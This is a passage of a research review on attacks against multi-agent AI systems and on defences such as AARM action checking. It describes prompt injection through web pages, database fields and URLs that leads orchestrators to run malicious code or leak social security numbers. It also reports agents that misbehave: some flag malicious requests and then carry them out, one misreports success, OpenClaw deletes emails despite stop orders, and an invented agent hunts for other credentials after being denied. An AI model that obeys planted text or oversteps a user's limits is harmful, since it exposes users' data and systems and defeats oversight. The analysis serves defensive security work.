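The OpenAI models ran malicious code far less often when the user asked for it outright. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the code, while GPT-4o-mini refused 86% and ran it in 6% of cases. When the same kind of code arrived through a web page, GPT-4o ran it in at least 58% of cases. Triedman and colleagues also tried three existing prompt-injection templates, which succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, but three templates are too few to show that ordinary prompt injection fails against these systems.

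The attack can succeed because each agent sees only part of it. The agent that reads the page does nothing harmful. The orchestrator sees what looks like a routine obstacle and runs no code itself. The agent that runs the code has never seen the page, and its instruction comes from the orchestrator it is supposed to obey. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) similarly concludes that no single agent has enough context to recognise the overall harmful aim.

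An agent that notices something wrong may still not stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. These are single episodes, but *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* also reports that orchestrators overrode refusals by trying another agent, though infrequently. In *TAMAS* (2025), another benchmark of multi-agent systems, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then carried it out.

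Models may also comply more readily with requests from other agents than with requests from people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested executed a malicious payload when a peer agent requested it. Making models better at refusing users' requests would not necessarily make them better at refusing requests from agents.

### Attacks that outlast the page

In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and built several variants. The company reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that these attacks are possible.

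In one example, the web-reading agent can save the user's preferences. A page planted by an attacker gets it to save a false preference for passing any code it finds to the agent that runs code. When the user later asks for a summary of a different page, the system runs the code on that page. A check that examined only the later request and its page would not reveal where the instruction came from.

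In another demonstration, a model inspects web content as a security check. The attack gets past it by putting the planted text in the web address, which the check doesn't cover. Trail of Bits concludes that designers should put security mechanisms in the orchestration layer, as fixed procedures that don't depend on an agent's judgement. This makes sense against planted text, which doesn't change the orchestrator's code, but an intruder who can change that code could also remove the mechanisms.

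The attacker does not need a malicious agent in the system either. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) first demonstrates the attack with an untrusted agent that sends crafted messages to its peers. It then shows that content planted in a search result can make a benign search agent carry out the same attack.

### Newer models

The models that Triedman and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the rates they measured describe early 2025. Later studies used different attacks, so they can't establish whether the original attack would still work, but they found that newer models differ greatly in how they handle planted text.

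*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests that involve legal documents and correspondence. All three models ran in the same agent program, OpenClaw, and planted text succeeded in 65.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, 59.1% against GPT-5.4 and 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks changed an argument, as in the sales example, by swapping the recipient of an email, and it succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2.

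A public competition produced much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it, and the rates are percentages of all attempts. Even so, 8,648 attacks succeeded, and every model was vulnerable.

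Neither study isolates an orchestrator's choice between sub-agents, but *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) does test multi-agent systems, with 36 runs for each of four models. Its "Telephone Loop Attack" compromised 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 50% with GPT-5.4, most with Claude 4.5 and none with Claude 4.6. Strengthening the agents' role descriptions almost eliminated successful attacks with Claude 4.5 but only reduced the rate to 67% with GPT-5.2. With the GPT models, successful attacks appeared as unexplained crashes, and no agent flagged the manipulation. A crash is less serious than running an attacker's code, so these rates are weak evidence about the hijacking that Triedman and colleagues measured.

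Upgrading the model may help least when the weakness is in the system's design. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied malicious tools that web pages offer to agents. In one condition where the attack depended on the tool being present, the average attack success rate fell from 100% with older models to 94% with newer ones. In another, where it depended on how the tool was described, the rate fell from 74% to 59%. The study did not cover orchestrators, but an orchestrator's reliance on its sub-agents' reports is also part of the system's design.

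### One planted record and several agents

Access control is an obvious defence against data theft because it should stop an assistant from giving users data they may not read. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with this protection. In it, an orchestrator worked with one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers, and the database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission.

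The attacker had no permission and planted text in a department-name field of the public table. A privileged user then asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text while looking up the answer, fetched the social security numbers, and told the orchestrator to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed this on to the email agent. As in Hardy's confused deputy, the access rules worked as designed, because every query was within the privileged user's permissions.

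Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of five models, using ten attacks in two versions. In one version the attacker knew the structure of the database, and in the other the attacker did not. A test succeeded only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The paper reports the expected number of queries per leak,

$$E = \left\lceil \frac{\text{total number of runs}}{\text{number of runs with a successful leak}} \right\rceil$$

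so a lower number means a more vulnerable system.

| Model in every role | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, or no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

The ranges cover three sizes of database. The single figure of 500 for o4-mini amounts to one leak in all 3,000 runs.

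These averages understate what a competent attacker could do, because they include attacks that hardly ever worked. Against GPT-4.1, an attack that combined several persuasion tactics needed 10 to 17 queries when the attacker did not know the structure, compared with 34 to 56 across all ten attacks. Naik and colleagues also note that in a company of 100 people, one leak per 500 queries could expose the data within five days. Their example implies about one query per person per day. The actual delay would depend on how often those queries reached the planted record.

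Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result did not hold when the sub-agents changed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the orchestrator. With the models' roles reversed, the system leaked at most once every 84 queries. An organisation that spends more on the orchestrator than on the agents that read outside text may therefore be putting the stronger model in the wrong place, though this experiment covers only one pair of models.

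With planted text in the database, GPT-4.1 answered the user's actual question correctly in 62% to 78% of runs, down from at least 92% without that text. Some users would therefore have noticed a poor answer, whereas a relay that rewrites calls can leave the user's task almost unaffected.

AppOmni, a security vendor, found a similar weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. An attacker who planted text in a record could redirect a harmless agent and use other agents on its team. By default, the agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not the attacker's. The Hacker News (2025) quotes AppOmni's Aaron Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni gives no success rates.

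### Labels on sub-agents

An orchestrator also reads descriptions of its own sub-agents, which may include the name of the model behind each one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests whether a false description can change which sub-agents the orchestrator relies on. Its 1,890 tasks each have four sub-agents, one of which has a private, risky goal. Some tasks display the wrong model, the wrong price and capability tier, or the wrong family, so that an outside model appears to belong to the orchestrator's own family. The study covers 27,826 valid runs on 16 systems, which combine eight orchestrator models with up to three agent programs each.

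Orchestrators running under OpenCode obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response governed the action rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The paper attributes such shifts to the labels alone, but its design makes this hard to establish. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of seven kinds of label, three risky goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. The mix of models behind the labels therefore cannot vary independently of them, and in the paper's examples the mix changes along with the label. Some of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% may come from the models rather than the labels.

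When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over systems. This is the study's most prominent figure, but it describes behavior seen in only 760 runs, fewer than 3% of the total. More often, the orchestrator had no contrary evidence. When it could consult as many sub-agents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

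Consulting all four sub-agents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action had finished, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases, which is a good reason to check actions before they run.

The researchers also tried three remedies, all with one model, MiniMax-M3. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine made final harm worse under all three agent programs, most clearly under OpenCode, where a model judge's harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1. A source with a verified identity can still give bad advice. Hiding the identity labels improved 20 of 24 comparisons, but final harm rose slightly under two of the three programs.

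### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, looked at more routes into a single system, a pipeline that analyses financial documents using an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 attacks with 50 payloads each, and counted an attempt as successful if the target acted outside its permitted scope.

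Planted text in tool outputs was the most effective route, with a 43% success rate, followed by messages between agents (31%), attacks on the orchestrator's coordination (28%) and direct user input (19%). The most successful single attack, at 48%, used a poisoned document aimed at the retrieval agent. An attack that made the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent succeeded 32% of the time. The orchestrator is a target in eight of the 14 attacks according to the text, but in nine according to the accompanying table. Either way, it is the most frequent target, which fits the description in *TAMAS* of orchestrators as a single point of failure. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of systems with a planner and an executor, also stresses the planner's vulnerability and reports attack success rates mostly above 70%.

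Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B but report only the highest rate for each attack, so no single model necessarily performed as badly as the full list suggests. They also raised the rates by refining payloads that failed in early rounds, though real attackers would do the same. All three models are old, so the rates are most useful for comparing routes within this pipeline.

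Paul and Nandy report that four defences together reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The results for the four categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, and the paper does not explain the difference. One defence, signing messages between agents and recording where they came from, cut the success rate of attacks through those messages from 31% to 2.8%. But a retrieval agent that faithfully reports a poisoned document will sign its report correctly, so only the record of origin could protect against that attack. Another defence, limiting each agent to the tools its role needs, would stop the database agent from sending email but would not stop the email agent from writing to the wrong person.

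### Which results can stand side by side

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) makes very different assumptions from the other studies. The attacker controls both the user's query and a hidden template inside one sub-agent. Each part looks harmless on its own, and the attack activates only if the query reaches that sub-agent. Arif, Lou and Zheng used small models and a simulated router, and counted an attack as successful when a marker appeared in the sub-agent's output.

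| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | A web page or file | The system tries to run the attacker's code | 58% to 90% with GPT-4o and a web page |
| Naik and colleagues | A field in a public table | Private data reach the attacker's address | One leak per 4 to 56 queries with three of five models |
| *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* | One sub-agent's context or label | The orchestrator acts on risky advice despite contrary evidence | 72.0% of runs with such evidence |
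| Paul and Nandy | Content that at least one agent processes | An agent acts outside its scope | 16% to 48% per attack, highest of three models |
| Arif and colleagues | The user's query and one sub-agent's template | A marker appears in the output | 60% to 65% on average after optimisation |

The first two studies are the closest match. In both, the attacker only plants content, every agent starts out honest, and success means the system carried out the attacker's final step. Their rates differ partly because Naik and colleagues average over ten attacks of very uneven quality and require several agents to move the data together. Paul and Nandy's rates cover much milder failures, since an agent can leave its scope without causing any harm. The 72.0% in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* measures a decision by the orchestrator, not attack success. The marker that Arif and colleagues count shows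 that the two parts met in the right place, but not that anything harmful followed.

Comparing these figures with the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% can't show how much danger an orchestrator adds, because the tasks, models and attackers all differ. Naik and colleagues tested this directly by having an attacker try to get a database agent to copy private data into the public table, both when the agent worked alone and when it worked under an orchestrator. When the attacker did not know the database's structure, GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries alone and once every 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. GPT-4.1-mini also became more vulnerable, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from no leaks to one every 78 to 500 queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack, and o4-mini leaked too rarely in either arrangement to show a clear difference.

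## Harmful instructions from an orchestrator that nobody has broken into

An orchestrator can send harmful instructions even without an attacker. The software may drop a condition the user set, or the model may interpret a narrow request so broadly that it opens files the user didn't mean to include.

### Conditions lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task fills too much of the window, the software replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Developers call this compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks and says agent systems trigger it well before the window is full. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, automatic compaction keeps what it "guesses is important" unless the user directs it.

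In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". OpenClaw started deleting emails and continued while she sent three orders to stop. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, she lost hundreds of emails and had to intervene physically.

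Yue's own diagnosis, compaction, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later orders. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction alone could cause such deletions. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b was given an inbox, tools to read and delete email, and the instruction not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30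 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those and in 28 of the other 75.

In one session printed in the paper, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The effect is the same as that of the changed request in the sales example, although nobody tampered with anything. A check that used the summary as its intent record would have approved the deletions.

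In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed the user's limits when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept those limits. When the summary left the limits out, the violation rate was 87%. The researchers ran this comparison in four areas that had already produced many violations, so 87% overstates the rate in ordinary use. The comparison does show that summarising is safe enough if the summary keeps the limits.

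Constraints often get lost when a long conversation is compacted into a summary. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and found that an average of 17% survived. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98%. Some of the conversations were artificial. In one set, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate chats to reach the required length, and a summary might reasonably drop an instruction given in the first. But results were also poor on real material, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from GitHub issues.

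*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Benchmark scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction on models with very large context windows, so a developer who watches only those scores would not notice the loss.

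Wang and colleagues' remedy stores constraints separately and appends them to the summary. It preserved over 90% of them, and the model then chose the compliant answer in 93.4% to 96.3% of two-option tests. But a model may still disobey a preserved constraint. In the inbox experiment, 13 sessions still had deletions when the instruction was repeated right after compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes constraints that compaction deletes from those that remain in a long conversation but that the model neglects.

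### A bug in Claude Code

Compaction discards text deliberately, but a bug can also discard it. According to its engineering report, Anthropic changed Claude Code on 26 March 2026 to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. InfoQ (2026) explains that the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Willison (2026) noted that the fault lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

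Six days later, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Users had not asked for it, but it affected how the agent carried out their requests.

Anthropic's report describes poorer work but no harmful actions. It also explains why such faults are hard to trace. The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Meanwhile, any check that used the agent's earlier reasoning as its record of intent could have been relying on an incomplete record.

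### Failure rates in multi-agent systems

A few incidents can't show which faults are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from seven agent frameworks into 14 types in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how the failures were distributed in an early version of that study, which drew on more than 200 recorded runs. The descriptions below follow *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025), and the examples apply them to the sales request.

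| Category | Share of failures | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or system design | 41.77% | An agent departs from its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop | The database agent ignores "Q3" and adds up the whole year |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Agents lose context, withhold information or ignore one another | The database agent finds that the figures are provisional but doesn't tell the orchestrator |
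| Task verification | 21.30% | Checks on the result are missing or wrong | The orchestrator reports success without checking who received the email |

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how likely a run is to fail. They also don't measure how much the orchestrator is to blame, because the first category includes sub-agents that disobey correct instructions. The second category matters a great deal for agents that work in sequence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked error can travel down the whole chain.

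The study's dataset later grew to a reported 1,642 runs, labelled by a language model, but *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found 1,242 runs in the public file. Labels from a model also need caution, because the judges in *MAESTRO* (2026) disagreed about the causes of failures even when given the same outputs and definitions. A fault on the list may also not have caused a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to its own agents and found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, they repeated steps needlessly in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

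The sample does suit the question of what orchestrators do wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some faults, such as losing conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. The compaction experiments partly support this, because even a capable model can't obey a condition that the software has removed from its input. However, a more capable model may also write better summaries.

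### From a client meeting to confidential strategy papers

An agent can stray from the user's request even when it has the full request, as in the intent drift that Errico describes. In his six-step example, an agent preparing for a meeting first looks up the client's account and searches the client's emails, which he considers reasonable. The mention of a competitor's pricing is a tangent, and the search for data on the competitor expands the scope of the task. That data mentions market analysis, which leads the agent further from the task, until it opens the confidential strategy documents.

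At two of the six steps, the agent only notices something in what it has read, so a pre-execution check would have just the other four to judge. Each of those four follows naturally from what the agent has just read, so a check that compares an action only with the previous one may never find a jump large enough to stop. The change is much clearer when the check compares the last action with the user's original sentence, and Errico's proposed controls measure drift from that sentence.

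It is harder to decide where the agent should have stopped. A salesperson whose client has brought up a competitor's prices may well want to know them, so searching for them could be the most useful part of the preparation. The request to "help me prepare" doesn't rule out that search. In Siu and colleagues' notation, a sensible judge could set $H_a = 1$ for the search but $H_a = 0$ for the strategy documents.

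The user may have permission to open those documents, in which case access control won't help. Once the agent has read them, their contents are in the model's context and could end up in the meeting notes. The user might then share confidential plans with the client without knowing where they came from.

Errico describes two other forms of drift. In one, a request to fix a bug grows into rewriting the login system, updating other software and changing security settings. In the other, the agent is denied permission and looks for different credentials instead of telling the user. The credential search is the easiest of these to stop, since a fixed rule can forbid it without measuring how far the agent has strayed. All of these cases are invented, so they don't show how often agents drift in practice.

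### A forbidden plan made of ordinary steps

An orchestrator can break an organisation's rules by doing what the user asked. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that sound routine but lead to such violations. In one scenario, an employee asks for a continuous feed of third-quarter customer account data to a cloud dashboard, so that board members can view it on their own devices. The orchestrator splits this into extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them with automatic updates. Each subtask is ordinary office work, but together they send personal data to an outside service without the approval that company policy requires.

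The paper treats this as an attack by an insider with normal access, who only sends one request. But an honest employee who didn't know the policy could send the same request and get the same plan.

Comparing this plan with the user's request would not help, because the plan fits the request. Ahad and colleagues had a model judge whether each subtask served the user's goal, and every subtask passed in all 14 scenarios. In some other scenarios, the orchestrator goes beyond the request, for instance by sending data to an outside destination the user never mentioned.

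To measure how well the subtasks avoid detection, the paper defines a fragmentation score. For a plan $P$ with subtasks $T_i$,

$$FS(P) = 1 - \max_i \max_{c \in C} f_c(T_i)$$

where $C$ is a set of safety classifiers and $f_c(T_i)$ is the score that classifier $c$ gives the subtask. A fragmentation score of 1 means that no classifier in the set reacted to any subtask. All 14 plans scored 1.

The orchestrator was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. A plan counted as a successful attack only if it met further conditions, including a high score for policy violation from one model judge and an "unsafe" verdict from another. In 10 of the 14 scenarios (71%), a plan met all the conditions.

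The proposed remedy is to check the whole plan before any sub-agent starts. Data-flow tracking first applies four fixed rules to detect data leaving the organisation, retrieval of more data than the task needs, automatic deployment without approval, and combinations of personal details that could identify someone. A second model, the Compositional Intent Verifier, then reads the plan and has to cite a policy clause that the plan violates. Together, the two methods caught all ten successful attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans.

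### How much 14 scenarios can show

The verifier was certain to catch all ten attacks, because an attack counted only if the verifier had judged it "unsafe". The result for data-flow tracking is more informative because it was not used to decide which attacks counted. It caught nine of the ten and raised no alarms on the harmless plans.

The researchers designed each of the four scenarios that didn't count to break a named policy clause, and the first judge scored all four as violations, but the verifier was uncertain about them. If they were real violations, the verifier alone caught 10 of 14, and the two methods together caught 13. The first judge's scores don't settle whether they were, because that judge also wrongly flagged 5 of 14 compliant requests.

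Detecting an attack didn't always stop it, either. Ahad and colleagues propose rejecting a plan automatically only when the verifier's confidence is above 0.85, and sending borderline cases to a person. Only four of the ten attacks exceeded that threshold. For two others, the verifier estimated the probability that the plan was unsafe at 0.12 and 0.23.

The results in the published version by Ahad and colleagues also undercut some of its claims about judging subtasks one at a time. According to the abstract, every subtask passed six families of classifiers, but one of them, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42. It also flagged 7 of 24 harmless subtasks, so it was not much use as a detector. The two classifiers used for the fragmentation score are general content filters. They were unlikely to flag an instruction to extract customer records, because nothing in its wording is offensive or dangerous.

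Ahad and colleagues' proof covers only the classifiers they scored, though they claim it shows that no better classifier of single subtasks could close the gap. When they asked a language model to look for violations in single steps, it found them in all 14 scenarios. One of the ten successes carries a note that its harm is visible in a single subtask, which leaves nine that fit the paper's central idea. A judge that knew the company's policy might catch many of these plans by checking one step at a time.

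The sample is also very small. If the scenarios were a random sample, 10 successes in 14 (71%) would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 92%, and no false alarms in eight plans with a false-positive rate as high as 37%. The scenarios were not random, because a model wrote three versions of each request and the researchers' procedure kept the one that scored best for evading filters, splitting into subtasks and sounding plausible. The 71% is therefore the success rate for requests selected to succeed. When the researchers wrote the requests themselves, the rate was 44%.

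The paper also concludes, from two models, that stronger orchestrators are more vulnerable. The project page by Ahad and colleagues gives 5 successes in 14 for the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. But that model produced a usable plan in only nine scenarios, so its success rate was 56% when it had a plan. A difference this small between two models can't establish a trend.

The tests used prompted models in place of the agents, so no real customer data moved. The data-flow rules match keywords in the plan, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that the rules miss some ways data could leave the organisation. The study is good evidence that a plan can break policy even when simple filters pass all its parts, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how well the remedy would work in a company.

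Checking the whole plan against policy could still help with the altered sales requests. If the orchestrator falsely adds an outside partner to the user's request, a company rule against sending sales figures to outsiders applies anyway. But the verifier reads the plan that the orchestrator gives it, so an intruder in the orchestrator could submit a harmless plan for review and send the sub-agents different instructions. Ahad and colleagues assume that nobody has modified the pipeline.

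## Stopping an action for checking before it runs

A verifier that reviews plans can approve one plan while the sub-agents receive another. AARM, a specification Errico published in February 2026, avoids this by checking each action just before it reaches a tool. A tool call is concrete enough to inspect even if the whole orchestration layer is compromised, so AARM holds the call until separate software decides what to do with it.

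### An action and its history

AARM describes an action as

$$a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)$$

In the sales example, $t$ is the email tool, $op$ is "send", and $p$ holds the parameters, such as the recipient, subject and body. The identity $id$ covers the employee, the service account, the agent's session and their permissions. The context $ctx$ holds the user's original request and what has happened since, and $ts$ is the time.

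The context grows after every action:

$$C_n = C_{n-1} \cup \{a_n, o_n, \delta_n\}$$

Here $o_n$ is the tool's output. The checking software itself computes $\delta_n$, which includes the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, whether the agent has moved beyond the resources the task should need, and the confidence level of the software's assessment. When the email call arrives, the software evaluates it together with the earlier database query.

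Keeping a history lets the check catch harm that builds up over several steps. One of Errico's sample rules denies an email to someone outside the company if the agent has already read personal data in that session. It would allow either action alone. But the rule doesn't check whether the email contains that data, so it would also block a harmless note to a supplier sent after the agent had looked up a customer. Errico lists tracking data through a model's context as an unsolved problem, since the model can paraphrase whatever it reads.

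The rule also needs the data to have sensitivity labels. AARM accepts labels from the data source, from pattern matching (for instance, for the format of a social security number) or from rules that assign a sensitivity to each tool. If none of these produces a label, the system must assume the highest sensitivity level. This is cautious, but the check could block a lot of ordinary work at a company that hasn't labelled its databases.

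### Five decisions

The software can return five decisions. "Allow" runs the action unchanged and "deny" blocks it. "Modify" runs it with different parameters, for example by replacing the proposed recipient with the approved mailing list. "Step up" pauses the action until a person approves it, and "defer" suspends it until more information arrives.

Errico sorts the actions that need special treatment into four categories.

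| Category | Normal rule | Effect of the context | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always blocked | None | Deny | Deleting the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allowed | The action conflicts with the request or the history | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading customer records |
| Context-dependent allow | Blocked | The user clearly asked for it | Step up or allow | Deleting records after a request to clean up test data |
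| Context-dependent defer | Either | Information is missing or contradictory | Defer | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window |

The software must defer an action when a rule refers to a part of the context that is still empty, or when two rules of equal priority disagree. If it computes a confidence score, it must also defer when the score is too low. Later actions that depend on a deferred one must wait too. If nobody resolves the deferral in time, the software denies the action by default. An attacker who creates confusion can therefore stop the work but can't get an action through by waiting. Errico acknowledges that too many approvals and deferrals would make a system unusable.

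### Semantic distance

AARM recommends measuring how far each action has strayed from the request, mainly to detect intent drift. The measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the original request $r_0$ and the current action $a_n$, the semantic distance is

$$d(r_0, a_n) = 1 - \text{cosine}(\text{embed}(r_0), \text{embed}(a_n))$$

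The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a larger $d$ means a less similar action. In Errico's sample record, an email to an outsider headed "Customer Data" has a distance of 0.72 from the request to summarise sales for the leadership. He doesn't give a score for the legitimate email, so it is unclear whether 0.72 is high.

A threshold on this number is a weak signal because similar subject matter is little evidence of permission. If an attacker changes only the recipient of the sales report, the embedding will probably barely change. An export of the customer table may score as closer to "sales" than a necessary step such as renewing an expired login, and any threshold that stops the export would then also stop the renewal. An attacker in the orchestrator can also copy the user's own words into the email's subject line to raise the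 score.

Errico suggests tracking drift over the whole session, using a running maximum or a moving average. A running maximum never falls, so one odd but legitimate step would keep the drift score high for the rest of the session. An attacker could lower a moving average by adding harmless sales queries to the session.

He sets no threshold and tells implementers to calibrate their own on sequences they know are harmless or malicious. He reports no test of the measure, and a system can meet AARM's basic level without using the measure. Computing embeddings may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action, whereas a fixed rule can take less than one. The score might help decide which actions a person should review, but it's a poor basis for allowing an action.

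### Four places to put the check

Errico compares four positions for the checking software. Each gives it different information and leaves an attacker different ways around it.

| Position | What the check receives | How an action can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Tool names, parameters and results | Direct web requests, shell commands, database connections outside the tool protocol |
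| Code inside the agent | The request, conversation, memory and any visible reasoning | A call through a path the code doesn't cover, or a change to the code |
| Operating-system kernel | Files opened, network connections made, programs started | An attack on the kernel, or running on another machine |
| Hook supplied by the agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor passes on | Any path where the vendor left out the hook |

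Code inside the agent has the most information about what the user wanted, but it runs in a layer that is untrusted under AARM. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, is much harder to bypass, but it has no access to the user's request. It also cannot distinguish an email to the leadership from an email to a competitor, since both are encrypted traffic to the same mail server. Errico therefore says that a kernel check alone cannot conform to AARM, and recommends it as a backstop behind one of the other checks.

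A gateway is a reasonable compromise if the network forces all tool traffic through it. Keeping the tools' passwords in the gateway also helps, because an orchestrator with its own password for the mail server could connect directly and bypass the gateway. The vendor's hook is the only option for an agent that runs entirely on someone else's computers, and the customer has to trust the vendor's claim that the hook covers every path.

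Checks that apply fixed rules add little delay. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies at operating-system level, slowed a replay of 68 recorded tool actions by 1.9% with 32 rules active, and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. No action broke a rule in those runs, so the figures don't include the time needed to handle a violation. *AgentWall* (2026), a rule-based check for agents on a user's own machine, took an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision. Its test was very small, and in one case it denied a deletion that it should have referred to the user.

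Asking a language model to judge actions is much slower and more expensive. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls and sends the critical ones to a model, which made an average of 7.8 decisions per coding task. This raised the cost by 38% and the time by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds. A related system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and added 356% to the time. Using a model to check every action against the user's request would cause a noticeable delay.

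### Who tells the check what the user asked for

Errico says a gateway can learn the user's request by receiving it when the session starts, inferring it from the pattern of actions, or getting it from the surrounding application. He recommends receiving it at the start. But the agent connects to the gateway, so in the obvious arrangement the orchestrator would supply the request. AARM doesn't require the user's own application to send the request or the user to sign it. At the basic level, a system only has to keep the request "when available".

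Recording the request at the start protects it from some later failures. If the orchestrator's code is uncompromised and sends the request to the gateway before reading anything else, neither text planted in the sales database nor compaction can alter the stored copy. With such a record, Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw not to act without her approval would have stayed in the gateway's log after the agent's summary dropped it, and a rule could have used it to hold the deletions.

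AARM doesn't protect against a changed request, which is the central problem with its design. An intruder in the orchestrator's code can open the session with a false request and later submit an action that fits it. Improving how the check compares the action with the request wouldn't help.

AARM's other safeguards were built for different problems. It recommends storing the context as a chain in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone can detect a later edit. This doesn't reveal a request that was already false when it arrived. The system also signs a receipt for every action, but if the request was false, the receipt would be a genuine, verifiable record of something the user never asked for. Deferral fails too, because the check can pause when a request is missing, but a false request lets it continue.

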